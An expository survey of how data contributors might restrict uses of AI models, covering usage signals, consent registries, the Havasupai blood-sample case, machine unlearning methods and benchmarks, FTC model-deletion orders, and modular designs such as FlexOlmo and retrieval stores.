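| CC Signals | What the publisher asks for in return | No |

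The first three signals mostly sort uses by technical stage. A publisher can let a search engine list an article but refuse to let a model train on it. This helps a newspaper that depends on visits to its site, but not someone who is happy for a model to train on their work as long as no police force uses that model. TDMRep, a protocol for declaring data mining preferences, lets a publisher attach custom rules, which could include "no surveillance". This would work only if the developer's crawler could process the rule and the developer agreed to follow it.

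Compliance is already poor for simpler requests. Research cited by the Sony AI researchers found that crawlers obey robots.txt less as its instructions get stricter, and that some pose as other crawlers that face fewer restrictions. In the EU, a signal can legally count as a copyright reservation, and the EDPB lists respect for robots.txt among the measures that help a developer justify scraping. Neither makes a condition about what happens after training legally binding.

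Even honest developers would struggle to obey signals about end uses because, as with individual vetoes, there would be too many to satisfy at once. The combined restrictions from millions of websites would soon rule out most of the uses people pay for, so a developer would sensibly skip every site that set a condition. The signal would then work as a plain refusal, and data from contributors who wanted to help with some uses would not be used at all.

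### Permission when the model is used

*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* proposes moving most of the decision to after training. Rightholders would still answer yes or no to training, which the paper considers a poor deal for them because they have to trust the developer indefinitely. It would add a check whenever someone asks the model for something, and another on where the user plans to publish the result.

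In this design, one piece of software works out what a user wants and which artists or works the request refers to. Another looks these up in a registry where rightholders have entered their conditions. If the conditions allow the request, the model generates the output and the system records it, so that the rightholder can be credited and paid. Anyone who isn't in the registry counts as having refused. Rightholders can change their conditions, set an end date for their permission or revoke it.

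The worked example concerns Grimes, a musician who lets people make songs with an AI version of her voice. A user asks for "Rolling in the Deep" in her voice. The registry shows that Grimes allows her voice on users' own material but not on other people's songs, so the system refuses and tells the user what would be acceptable.

Such a registry can record quite precisely which uses a person allows, and a singer could use it to rule out political advertisements. But it only works when a request names somebody. A voice actor's clone always has an identifiable owner. A soldier who asks a chatbot to summarise a report doesn't name a novelist, and a drone that matches camera images to a map doesn't name a Pokémon Go player, so there is nobody to look up in the registry. The Sony AI researchers concede a similar limit, which is that nobody can give permission on behalf of a whole musical genre.

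They also acknowledge that users will try to cheat and that somebody would have to run the registry. A user who wants a campaign song can claim to want a birthday song, and a deployer with a copy of the weights can run the model without the check. The design therefore suits music services that keep their models on their own computers and already pay rightholders.

### Experience from medical research

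Medical researchers have asked people to consent to particular uses for much longer than AI companies have. One of the best-known failures involved Arizona State University and the Havasupai, a small tribe whose reservation lies in the Grand Canyon. Starting in 1990, researchers from the university took blood from more than 200 members, who understood that the project was about diabetes, a serious problem in the tribe. The consent form referred more broadly to "behavioral/medical disorders".

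In 2003 a tribe member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university and learned that researchers had used the samples for other work. They had studied schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of peoples from Asia, which contradicts the tribe's account of its origins. The tribe and some of its members sued. A trial court dismissed the case, but an appeal court revived it in 2008. In April 2010 the university's governing board settled, paying $700,000 to 41 members, returning the remaining blood and promising other help to the tribe.

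The geneticist in charge maintained that the members had agreed to wider research. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the form or the members' understanding of the project set the limits of their consent. As in the Pokémon Go dispute, people were invited to take part for a narrow purpose, agreed to broad terms, and in some cases found the later use repugnant. The Havasupai had the stronger complaint, since the researchers dealt with them face to face and could easily have asked again.

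The settlement returned the blood but couldn't undo the studies. This is also the usual rule in medical research: participants may withdraw at any time, and researchers then stop collecting data from them and often destroy their samples, but keep the results they already have. Under the EU's clinical trials regulation, withdrawal doesn't affect the use of data obtained beforehand. The rule makes sense in drug trials because people often leave over side effects, and deleting their records would make a drug look safer than it is. UK Biobank, a large British health database, offers participants a "no further use" option, which ends new research on their data but can't remove it from finished analyses.

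A developer could argue that a trained model is a finished analysis, and it is in the sense that training is over and others may have built on it. But the finding in a published paper on schizophrenia stays the same, while new customers keep putting a model to new uses, and some of those customers didn't exist when the contributor withdrew. The drug safety argument doesn't apply to most commercial models either. The medical rule is a fair precedent for letting past uses stand, but a weaker one for allowing unlimited new uses of the same weights.

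Medicine also has ethics committees, which review a study before it starts and can refuse a new use of old samples, while developers who scrape the web face no such review. The committees' reach is limited, though, because researchers in the United States can generally reuse samples without consent if nobody can identify the donors. Anonymity removes the protection there much as it does under the GDPR. Even carefully obtained consent comes from individuals, but the migration studies made claims about the origins of all the Havasupai, including those who had never given blood and so had nothing to withdraw.

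## Removing a contribution from a trained model

A right to withdraw a work or have personal data erased does much less for people if the developer can't remove the material from a trained model. Computer scientists have studied this problem for about a decade under the name machine unlearning. Retraining the model without the material certainly works, but it costs about as much as the first training run. The cheaper methods are far less reliable. Better methods still wouldn't help much when contributors object to a model's uses, because removing one person's material hardly changes what a large model can do.

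### What counts as removal

A developer can delete a book from its files, but nobody can isolate and remove the book's influence on the model's weights. Training is cumulative, so a text that shifts the weights early affects every later adjustment. Researchers therefore define removal by comparison with a model trained without the text.

Call the training data D and the part to remove F, the "forget set". Training involves chance, since the software starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning by comparing the whole range of models that each route could produce, with their probabilities:

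distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D without F)

Anyone who inspected such a model, weights included, would find nothing to show that the developer had ever used F.

Approximate unlearning allows some difference, which two tolerances limit. Take any property that a model might have, such as reciting the first line of a particular song. In the version that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out, the following must hold for every such property, and must still hold when the two models swap places:

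Pr[retrained model has it] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model has it] + δ

The first tolerance, ε, limits the ratio between the two probabilities to e^ε, and δ allows a small extra gap. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that full retraining achieves zero for both. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, and that one in five models retrained without the song would recite the line anyway. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the unlearned model must recite it with a probability between roughly 17% and 23%.

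Neither definition requires the developer to remove all information about a work from a model. A model that never trained on a song might still reproduce a line of it because it trained on reviews that quote the lyrics. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that if a model retrained without the work would answer a question correctly, the unlearned model should too. A chatbot may therefore still be able to describe a novel's plot after the developer has perfectly removed the book's contribution.

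### Retraining part of a model

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, devised a way to get the guarantee of full retraining while retraining only a small part. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. The developer divides the data at random into groups called shards, with each item in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard and passes no information between them.
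3. Within each shard it adds the data in slices, and saves a copy of the model before adding each new slice.
4. When a user asks something, every model answers and the software combines the answers, for example by majority vote.
5. To delete an item, the developer goes back to the copy it saved before the item's slice, and trains that one model forward again without the item.

Suppose a company splits a million labelled photographs into 20 shards of 50,000, each divided into 50 slices of 1,000, and trains one model on each shard. A photographer asks it to remove a picture in the 30th slice of the 7th shard. The other 19 models never used the picture, so only the 7th needs retraining. The company deletes the picture and goes back to the copy of that model saved after 29 slices. It trains that copy on the first 30 slices together, then on the first 31, and so on up to all 50. If every stage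 makes the same number of passes through the data, this takes about 66% of the work of training the 7th model, or 3.3% of the work of training all 20.

Savings shrink as requests accumulate. For N items, S shards and K requests that the company handles in one batch, Bourtoule and colleagues calculate how many items it should expect to retrain on, leaving slices aside:

expected cost = N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

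The term (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that no request falls in a given shard, so the part in the large brackets is the share of shards that the company has to redo. For the company with a million photographs and 20 shards, the formula gives:

| Requests in the batch | Photographs to retrain on | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,999 | 5% |
| 5 | about 226,000 | 23% |
| 20 | about 641,000 | 64% |
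| 60 | about 954,000 | 95% |

In their experiments, too, the advantage disappeared once there were about three times as many requests as shards. Handling requests one by one would be worse, since 60 separate deletions would mean retraining on about 3 million photographs, as much as three full training runs. More shards would help, but each model would then learn from less data.

SISA reduced accuracy only slightly on easy tasks. With 20 shards and 50 slices, it was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a dataset of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the share of photographs for which the right label was among the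 model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

In another experiment, Bourtoule and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by starting from a model they had already trained on public pictures. But a company that did this could remove only the pictures it added afterwards, so the method would not help people whose work trained the starting model.

The guarantee also requires that people's removal requests not depend on how the trained models behave, a condition that *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) examines. A songwriter who asks for removal because a chatbot recited her lyrics violates this condition, but one who asks because she read about an army contract probably doesn't. Developers can restore the guarantee by drawing each shard independently of the others.

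Large language models are a bigger obstacle. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls SISA's overhead prohibitive at their scale. A developer also has to choose SISA before training, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody can apply it afterwards to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3. Newer language models with parts that a developer can switch off have to be designed that way before training too. Niantic's millions of local networks, each trained on a single place, happen to resemble shards, but its large geospatial model pools everything.

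### Editing the finished weights

Most work on language models therefore tries to adjust the existing weights. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, shifting each weight in the direction that increases the error on the forget set. The method has no built-in stopping point, and the model uses the same weights for every other subject, so gradient ascent can ruin the model. Developers usually add a second term that penalises errors on text they want to keep, and choose how strongly it counts.

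*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a gentler version, usually shortened to NPO. It adapts a technique that trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer, and keeps only the half about the answer to avoid. For a passage in the forget set, let r be the probability that the edited model gives to the passage, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. The quantity that NPO minimises then simplifies to:

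(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

The strength of the push against the passage is 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the push is also 1, the same as in gradient ascent. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength, but NPO eases off as the passage becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the push falls to two-thirds when the passage is a thousand times less likely than before, and to under a fifth when it is ten billion times less likely. These drops in probability are less extreme than they sound, because the probability of a long passage is the product of the probabilities of all its words.

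Other methods subtract the change in the weights that extra training on the forget set would cause, scramble the model's internal signals on certain subjects, or train it to reply "I don't know". Developers can also leave the weights alone and filter the outputs. Yoon and colleagues argue that few of these methods should be called unlearning, because their designers target the model's outputs and don't compare the result with a model retrained without the data. The distinction matters to contributors, since a filter that stops a chatbot from quoting a novel doesn't help a novelist who wants the book out of the model.

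### What the benchmarks measured

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tested four methods of unlearning and found that none worked well. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, so that no model could have read about them elsewhere. They trained a chatbot further on all 200, used each method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them, and compared the results with a chatbot given the further training on only the remaining authors. For each question, they measured how probable each chatbot made wrong answers relative to the right one, then ran a statistical test for a difference between the two. They also checked whether the edited chatbot still knew the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

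Later methods did better. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, a 2025 method named UNLEARN passed the test at all three sizes with almost no loss of general ability. But the chatbot learned about the invented authors in a short round of extra training on 4,000 questions and answers. A chatbot learns a real novel during its main training run, along with reviews, quotations and imitations, and the novel is probably much harder to remove. Yoon and colleagues add that some researchers who use TOFU skip the comparison with the retrained chatbot and only check whether the edited one fails to answer. Under that check, a chatbot that refused every question about an author would get a perfect score.

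In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight removal methods on the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. They judged the methods partly by what the person requesting removal wants, which is for the model not to reproduce the text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data. They also considered what the company wants, which is for the model to stay good at everything else and for the method to cope with large removals and with one request after another.

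Most methods reduced copying and knowledge of the texts to some degree, but only one avoided severe leaks about what had been in the training data. Removing too much can leak this information as well as removing too little, because if a model does much worse on one book than on books it has never seen, an observer can infer that the book was removed. NPO was among the best at suppressing the texts, but it made the models much worse in general and worked poorly for larger removals and repeated requests. Lee and colleagues concluded that the methods were not yet ready for real use.

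### Gone or hidden

A model that fails to answer may have lost the information or may just have stopped producing it. Researchers can tell which by training the edited model a little more and measuring how quickly the information returns. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) compared edited models with the original after the same further training. On information from the main training run, the edited models reached more than 88% of the original's accuracy, so the methods had mostly hidden the information.

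Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran a broader set of tests in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. In one, they tried to remove scientific abstracts and computer code from a model with six billion weights. Gradient ascent, with a term to protect other text, lowered the model's accuracy on the abstracts and code from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the step size. After a single round of training on the removed texts, accuracy was back at about 77%. The method also lowered accuracy on the text it should have protected from 65.5% to between 53% and 59%, nearly as big a drop as on the texts it was meant to remove.

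Recovering accuracy by training on the removed texts is weak evidence that a model retained them, since a model that had never seen them would learn from them too. But Xu and colleagues also recovered accuracy by training on unrelated text, though more slowly. They found one case in which targeted removal seemed to last, but they describe this as exceptionally hard to achieve. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods and similarly found that they tended either to leave the information recoverable or to damage the model badly.

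*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers an explanation for how a model can keep information it seems to have forgotten. The large body of a language model turns a question into internal signals, and its last stage turns those signals into words. An editing method can make the last stage insensitive to a subject while the signals still carry the information. The paper derives a minimum amount of information that remains in the signals, and changes to the last stage can't reduce that minimum.

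Hidden information can also come back by accident. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which it returned when people rephrased a question or asked in another language, when someone trained the model a little further, or when engineers rounded the weights to save memory. All of these happen routinely once a model is deployed. A company that adapts a model to its own business might restore a contributor's text without knowing the developer had suppressed it.

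In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich judges treated memorised lyrics as a copy inside the model. On that reasoning, lyrics that OpenAI had only hidden, rather than removed, would presumably still be a copy, although GEMA would have found this harder to prove if the model had not reproduced them in response to simple prompts.

Contributors can't check for themselves whether a developer has removed their contribution from a model. Maini and colleagues cite a proof that in some situations nobody can verify unlearning, even with a record of the whole training run. Bourtoule and colleagues propose using the training procedure itself as evidence, because following SISA correctly guarantees the removal. An auditor with access to the company's systems would still have to confirm that the developer followed it.

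### One author's influence

Measuring how much one contribution matters takes another comparison. Triantafillou and colleagues give a formula for the influence of a training item on the model's answer to some question:

Pr[a model trained on everything answers correctly] − Pr[a model trained without the item answers correctly]

If a model is tested on an item from its own training data, the difference between its probability of answering correctly with and without that item in training measures memorisation. Estimating these probabilities well takes many training runs, which isn't feasible for the largest models. Researchers can approximate the answer with influence functions, which use one finished model to estimate how its outputs would change if an item had been given slightly less weight in training. Bourtoule and colleagues describe influence functions as hard to apply to complex networks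 and say they require a lot of computation.

An author's share of the training text gives a rough idea of how much removing their work would affect the model. Suppose an author has published a million words, about ten novels, and the corpus has 10 trillion, so the author wrote one ten-millionth of it. Suppose also that doubling a corpus removes a fifth of the errors that more data could fix. Leaving out the author's work would then raise those errors by about 0.000003%, and leaving out 10,000 such authors would raise them by about 0.03%. These figures are invented, but even if the true effect were a hundred times larger, no customer would notice one author's departure. Two training runs on identical data would almost certainly differ by more.

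These averages hide exceptions. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate one with a drawing of a dataset full of circles and a few stars. When a developer removes two circles and a star, the retrained model still recognises the two circles, because it learned from the other circles, but it no longer recognises the star. A novel about unhappy marriages is like a circle, because many other novels cover the subject. The only published grammar of a small language is like the star, and removing it could erase most of what the model learned about the language. Armies mostly want abilities that a model learned from millions of people, so removing one unusual contribution would seldom affect them.

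Removing contributions has a larger effect on a narrow model. The workers who labelled drone footage for Project Maven supplied a large share of what the software learned about telling buildings from trees. If all of them could have withdrawn their labels, Google would have had to pay others to do the work again. A single withdrawal among hundreds of labellers would still have made little difference. Only a model such as a voice clone depends on one contributor, so removing that person's recordings and retraining leaves the company with no product.

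### Removing data or removing an ability

Even if the developer perfectly removed the author's million words by retraining, the army's chatbot would summarise intelligence reports as well as before. Exact unlearning requires the new model to match one that was never trained on the author's books, and that model would also have summarised well.

Removal can still be worthwhile even if it doesn't change the course of a war, just as a conscientious objector can have good reason to stay at home. An author who thinks that supplying an army is complicity wants to take no part in it, and exact removal takes the author's work out of the model. Approximate removal doesn't guarantee this, because the work may be hidden rather than removed.

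An author who wants to stop the use needs the developer to remove an ability, which Triantafillou and colleagues treat as a different problem from removing particular examples. They suggest calling the removal of examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole behaviour or concept. In the same year, Yoon and colleagues proposed keeping "unlearning" for particular examples and finding other words for the rest. Both groups agree that researchers have confused the two problems.

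Removing an ability means undoing what the model learned from everyone who contributed to it. Developers might manage this for a narrow skill such as spotting vehicles in aerial photographs, but traffic planners and rescue teams need that skill too. Removing a general skill such as summarising is a bigger problem, because a model that can't summarise an intelligence report can't summarise a medical study either. An author can reasonably claim control over a million words of their own, but has no comparable claim over the other ten trillion words in the training data, or over what everybody else does with the model.

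Bogen and colleagues, 37 computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, make a thorough case against expecting too much of unlearning. They distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs, and argue that neither can replace the other. For example, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. These included no unlicensed studio pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they did include people's holiday photographs from Disney World, from which the model learned to draw something very like Mickey. Suppressing outputs, in turn, requires keeping information about what is suppressed, because a filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to be able to recognise him.

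Even together, the two can control only what the model outputs, not how people use it. Bogen and colleagues stress that someone can put a harmless answer to a harmful use, and that no one can rule this out in advance by editing the weights. They give the example of a chemist who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks the model to explain one innocent step. In a military office, the harmless answer might be a translated letter or a tidy spreadsheet. Unlearning appeals to people, they suggest, because it offers the hope of a model that can do "everything but X", and they think policymakers should give up that hope.

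They also predicted that the technical methods were unlikely to improve much soon. That looks slightly too pessimistic for tests like TOFU and about right for information from the main training run. Their main argument doesn't depend on the prediction, because even a perfect method for removing data would leave the army with a working model.

### Orders to delete whole models

Regulators sometimes avoid these difficulties by making a company delete the entire model, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used this remedy several times. Its best-known order was against Everalbum, the Californian maker of the photo storage app Ever.

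According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum took millions of faces from users' photographs, combined them with public datasets and used them to develop face recognition software for business customers. It didn't give those customers the photographs. It also kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. NBC News reported in 2019 that the company was offering the software to the police and the military. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete the photographs of people who had left, and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs.

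The case closely resembles the Pokémon Go dispute, since the customers received software rather than pictures, and the order covered the software. But the FTC acted because Everalbum had misled its users about face recognition and deletion, and a company that had described its plans honestly would have been much safer. The order removed the users' contribution, but Everalbum, by then called Paravision, continued to sell face recognition. It said that it had already released a new model that used no Ever photographs.

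In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, also agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In 2023 the FTC required Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, to delete models derived from customers' videos that the company had reviewed unlawfully. That year it also required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete algorithms developed with images from its face recognition system, which had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In all these cases the company had collected the data from its own customers, and the FTC could identify the product that the data had gone into.

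Deleting a general-purpose model would be far more drastic. Bogen and colleagues think that requiring this whenever one person asks for erasure would be an extreme reading of the GDPR, since the model would also contain thousands of other people's data. A regulator would more plausibly order retraining, so it matters what retraining developers can manage.

In 2024 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted on how people could exercise their rights over data used to train generative AI. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* reports that developers and industry bodies mostly said retraining a model to erase someone's data would be impractical or not technically feasible, and wanted to filter the model's outputs instead. Civil society groups replied that a developer who can't respect people's rights is operating unlawfully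 and should retrain on lawful data. The ICO received only 28 responses from organisations, 11 of them from the creative industries and three from technology firms.

The ICO replied to the developers that filters may not be enough because they don't remove the data from the model, and said it had received no clear and verifiable evidence of practical measures. If a model contains personal data, the ICO expects the company to have a way to handle requests about the model as well as the training files. But it accepts that a company relying on legitimate interests can sometimes refuse erasure.

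The developers' claim conflates editing a finished model with retraining it. Editing a model so that it truly loses one person's data is close to infeasible at present, as the tests show. Developers know how to retrain without the data, but doing so is expensive. Honouring requests at the next scheduled training run would avoid most of that expense, as it would for withdrawn works, but the developer would still have to find the material.

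Finding a person's contribution can be hard. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove pictures of someone should cover family photographs, or pictures in which the person is only in the background. Some developers will say they can't tell whose data is whose. Niantic might say this, because it kept its scans separate from players' accounts. The ICO says a company in this situation must let people supply details that would identify their data. A player who remembers which fountain they filmed, and on which afternoon, might be able to do so.

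## Models built so that data can be switched off

A developer can make data much easier to remove by deciding before training to give each data owner a separate part of the model, or to keep the data outside the weights. Some of these designs could let a hospital withhold its data from an army while still sharing it with clinics. They would help an individual blogger much less.

### How FlexOlmo works

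The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, released the language model FlexOlmo with several universities in July 2025. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and in a mixture of experts each layer has several interchangeable blocks of weights, called experts. A small router in each layer picks a few of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually train all the experts together, but Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, have each data owner train its own:

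1. Ai2 trains a base model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public web text, then freezes it.
2. Each owner copies the base to its own computers and adds a module, meaning one new expert in every layer. The module starts as a copy of the base's experts, and the owner trains only the module, on 50 billion tokens. Because every module learns to work beside the same frozen base, modules trained apart still fit together.
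3. The owner also trains a router entry, a list of numbers that summarises what its data is like.
4. Ai2 puts the modules and router entries side by side in one model. Nobody pools any data or trains the modules together.
5. To exclude an owner's data, whoever runs the model deletes that owner's module and router entry.

For each token, the router compares the token with every entry, picks the four experts that match best and gives each a share according to its score:

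layer's output = sum over the chosen experts of (expert's share × expert's output)

If the operator deletes a module, the router chooses among the others. In the basic version this is exact unlearning, because no other module was trained on the departing owner's data. An optional last step tunes all the router entries together on public text that resembles the owners' data, which raises the average score from 51.3 to 52.4. After that step, the other entries may carry a faint trace of the deleted module, so a strict developer would redo the tuning without that module.

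### What separation costs

Ai2 had no hospital records, so Shi and colleagues used seven collections as stand-ins for private data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. They first tried the method on three of them and compared the result with models whose developer could pool all the data.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public base alone | 36.9 |
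| Best earlier method of combining separately trained models | 43.4 |
| One model trained on half the pooled data, at the same computing cost | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| One model trained on all the pooled data, at twice the computing cost | 51.5 |

Keeping the data apart therefore lowered the average score by about four points, compared with a developer who had no restrictions and twice the computing budget. With all seven collections, FlexOlmo had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion of them for each token. It averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the base model. That is a gain of 24%, so the 41% that Shi and colleagues report must come from a different way of averaging.

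When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. In a newsletter, Ai2 (2025) quoted its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, as saying that an owner could opt out "without any major damage".

This is a drawback for a contributor who wants to stop a use. The public base scored 76.0 on writing news articles, against 80.7 for the full model, so a propaganda office could still use it to write competent news articles if every news publisher withdrew their data. In mathematics, the base scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5. The owners of the mathematical texts could probably remove most of that ability by withdrawing their data, which gives them far more bargaining power than the news publishers.

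Shi and colleagues also tested whether someone with the weights could recover the private data. They gave the models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and generated ten continuations of each. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The base model produced 0.1% of the documents despite never having seen them. The figure was 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics module and 1.6% for a separate model trained on the mathematics data. A model that they deliberately overtrained reproduced 60%, so the test could detect copying.

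For a hospital, 0.7% would mean 70 of every 10,000 patient records. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise so that no single record noticeably affects the result. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### Work since FlexOlmo

Each FlexOlmo module adds about 4.3 billion weights, so the model soon becomes too large for ordinary computers. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) says the design works with "only a handful of experts". It describes a Danish project in which hospitals, universities and public bodies would contribute to Danish-language models without handing over their data. For that project, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (*FlexMoRE*, 2026) kept the base at full size and stored only a compressed version of the difference between each module and the base. Their best version had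 10.75 billion weights instead of 33.27 billion and scored slightly higher on average (47.18 against 45.46).

Other successors perform better but make it harder to switch off one owner's data completely. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. Freezing everything except the module no longer worked. A tool-use module scored 20.3 when they froze the shared layers and 46.4 when they let some of those layers change. For the last stage of training, they unfroze all the shared layers and then averaged the different owners' versions. The resulting model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on everything. But the averaged layers presumably keep something from every owner, so deleting one module would no longer remove all of that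 owner's influence. If the developer had kept the separate versions, it could average them again without the departed owner's.

Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026), in *MetaMoE*, found another weakness in FlexOlmo. Its router entries start as an average of the owner's private documents, so sharing them could reveal the general character of a hospital's records. *MetaMoE* mixes public examples into the average. It also beat FlexOlmo on tests with text, photographs and satellite images. However, it ends by training all the modules together on public data, which again makes each owner's module less separate from the others.

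In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped experts by subject rather than by data owner. They trained 128 experts per layer jointly and made all the tokens in a document draw on the same limited pool of experts, so that groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as mathematics or code. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with ten for an ordinary mixture of experts. A developer could use this method to give a clinic only the medical part of a model. The method doesn't help a contributor withdraw, because a blogger's posts on cooking and politics would train different groups of experts, and each group would also learn from other people's writing.

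### A hospital and a blogger

With FlexOlmo, a hospital could refuse military customers and still help others, such as clinics. It would train its module on its own premises and limit by contract which customers the developer may load the module for. The army could still get the model, but without the hospital's module. Deletion and the GDPR's rights can't provide this kind of restriction by use. The developer would have to check each customer, because the router can't enforce the restriction. It sends tokens to the hospital's module when they resemble the hospital's data, regardless of who is using the model or why.

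If a patient objects but the hospital doesn't, the patient is in a weaker position. As with SISA, someone would have to retrain the part of the model trained on the patient's records, though here that is only the hospital's module.

A single blogger could hardly use the design. Each owner trained on 50 billion tokens, and a million words is only about 1.3 million tokens, so the blogger would have to repeat the blog some 38,000 times. The resulting module would mostly reproduce the blog. At the speed Ai2 trained the base, 50 billion tokens would also take at least 1,800 hours on one high-end AI chip. A large hospital could afford to rent the chip for that long, but most individuals could not.

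With a module for each of fifty institutions, FlexOlmo would have about 220 billion weights, an ordinary size for a large model. Giving each of a million bloggers a module would take 4.3 quadrillion weights, nearly 30 times as many as all of Niantic's local networks combined. Compression on the scale of FlexMoRE would reduce that to roughly 600 trillion, but the router would still have to choose among a million modules for every token.

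The practical alternative is one module per group. A blogging platform could train a module on all its users' posts, much as Ai2 did with Reddit, but the platform would decide when to switch it off, and its users' posts would be mixed together inside the module. Niantic Spatial could in principle have trained one module on players' scans and another on its business customers' data, and supplied Vantor with only the customers' module. That would have met De Hingh's objection to military use without any player having to leave.

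None of this affects the public base, which may already contain most of the blogger's posts. Nobody can switch the base off, because every module depends on its shared layers. Retraining it without the blogger's posts would also mean retraining every module, which Morrison and colleagues report is necessary even when the base is upgraded. Repeated retraining is a nuisance for the hospital, but it also gives the hospital a regular opportunity to refuse.

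### Keeping the data outside the weights

A developer can also keep contributors' material in a searchable store that the model uses when it answers questions. Software splits the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model along with the question. Deleting a passage stops the model from using it in any later answer, with no retraining.

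Such a store can keep each author's name and conditions with their passages. If the blogger's posts were marked "no defence customers", the search would skip them whenever an army asked a question. The store can also record which answers used a passage, which contributors to an ordinary model can't find out.

How much this matters depends on how much of the model's ability comes from the store. OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025), a position paper from an organisation that develops privacy software, cites RETRO, a model with 7.5 billion weights that matched OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, by consulting a store. Facts can evidently be kept outside the weights. But the model still needs its weights to read and write, and it learned those skills from somebody's text. If the developer also trained the model on the blog, deleting the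 blog from the store does not undo that training.

### Letting owners choose the queries

OpenMined wants to go further with what it calls attribution-based control. Users would choose which sources an answer draws on, and the owners of those sources would choose which answers to support. OpenMined argues that owners currently have to support every future answer or none.

According to the paper, the problem is that training adds up the effects of many examples, and a sum doesn't reveal its parts. A total of 7 could come from 1 and 6 or from 2 and 5. OpenMined would limit this mixing to knowledge that nobody owns, such as grammar and arithmetic. Differential privacy would filter out anything that came from only a few sources, and that material would stay on servers its owners control. The model would consult those servers over a network for each question, and encryption would stop the developer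 from copying the data.

A hospital could then refuse the army directly, without relying on the developer to do it. But it would need to know who was asking, and an army could send its questions through a contractor. If the system also encrypted the questions, the hospital couldn't read them to judge their purpose. The blogger could set a standing rule and leave a hosting company to apply it. A refusal withholds only the refuser's own data, so millions of people could refuse different uses without blocking one another, but a single blogger's refusal would rarely prevent a use.

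Nobody has shown that such a system works as a whole. OpenMined lists three assumptions that still need testing: that a network can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge, that it can divide the source-specific knowledge by owner, and that it can combine the pieces efficiently. Some of OpenMined's evidence comes from recognising handwritten digits, a very easy task by current standards. Even on that task, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 90% in one experiment with differential privacy.

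### Data that only one model can read

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Catch-Only-One*, protect the data itself, by altering it so that only one authorised model can use it. The first layer of a neural network barely reacts to some kinds of change in its input. If W stands for that layer's weights, x for a picture and d for carefully chosen noise, then:

W(x + d) ≈ Wx

The noise barely affects the authorised model, but it does affect a model with a different first layer. In a test on ImageNet photographs with very heavy noise, the authorised model's accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 80.3% on clean pictures, while the other models' accuracy fell to about 0.1%.

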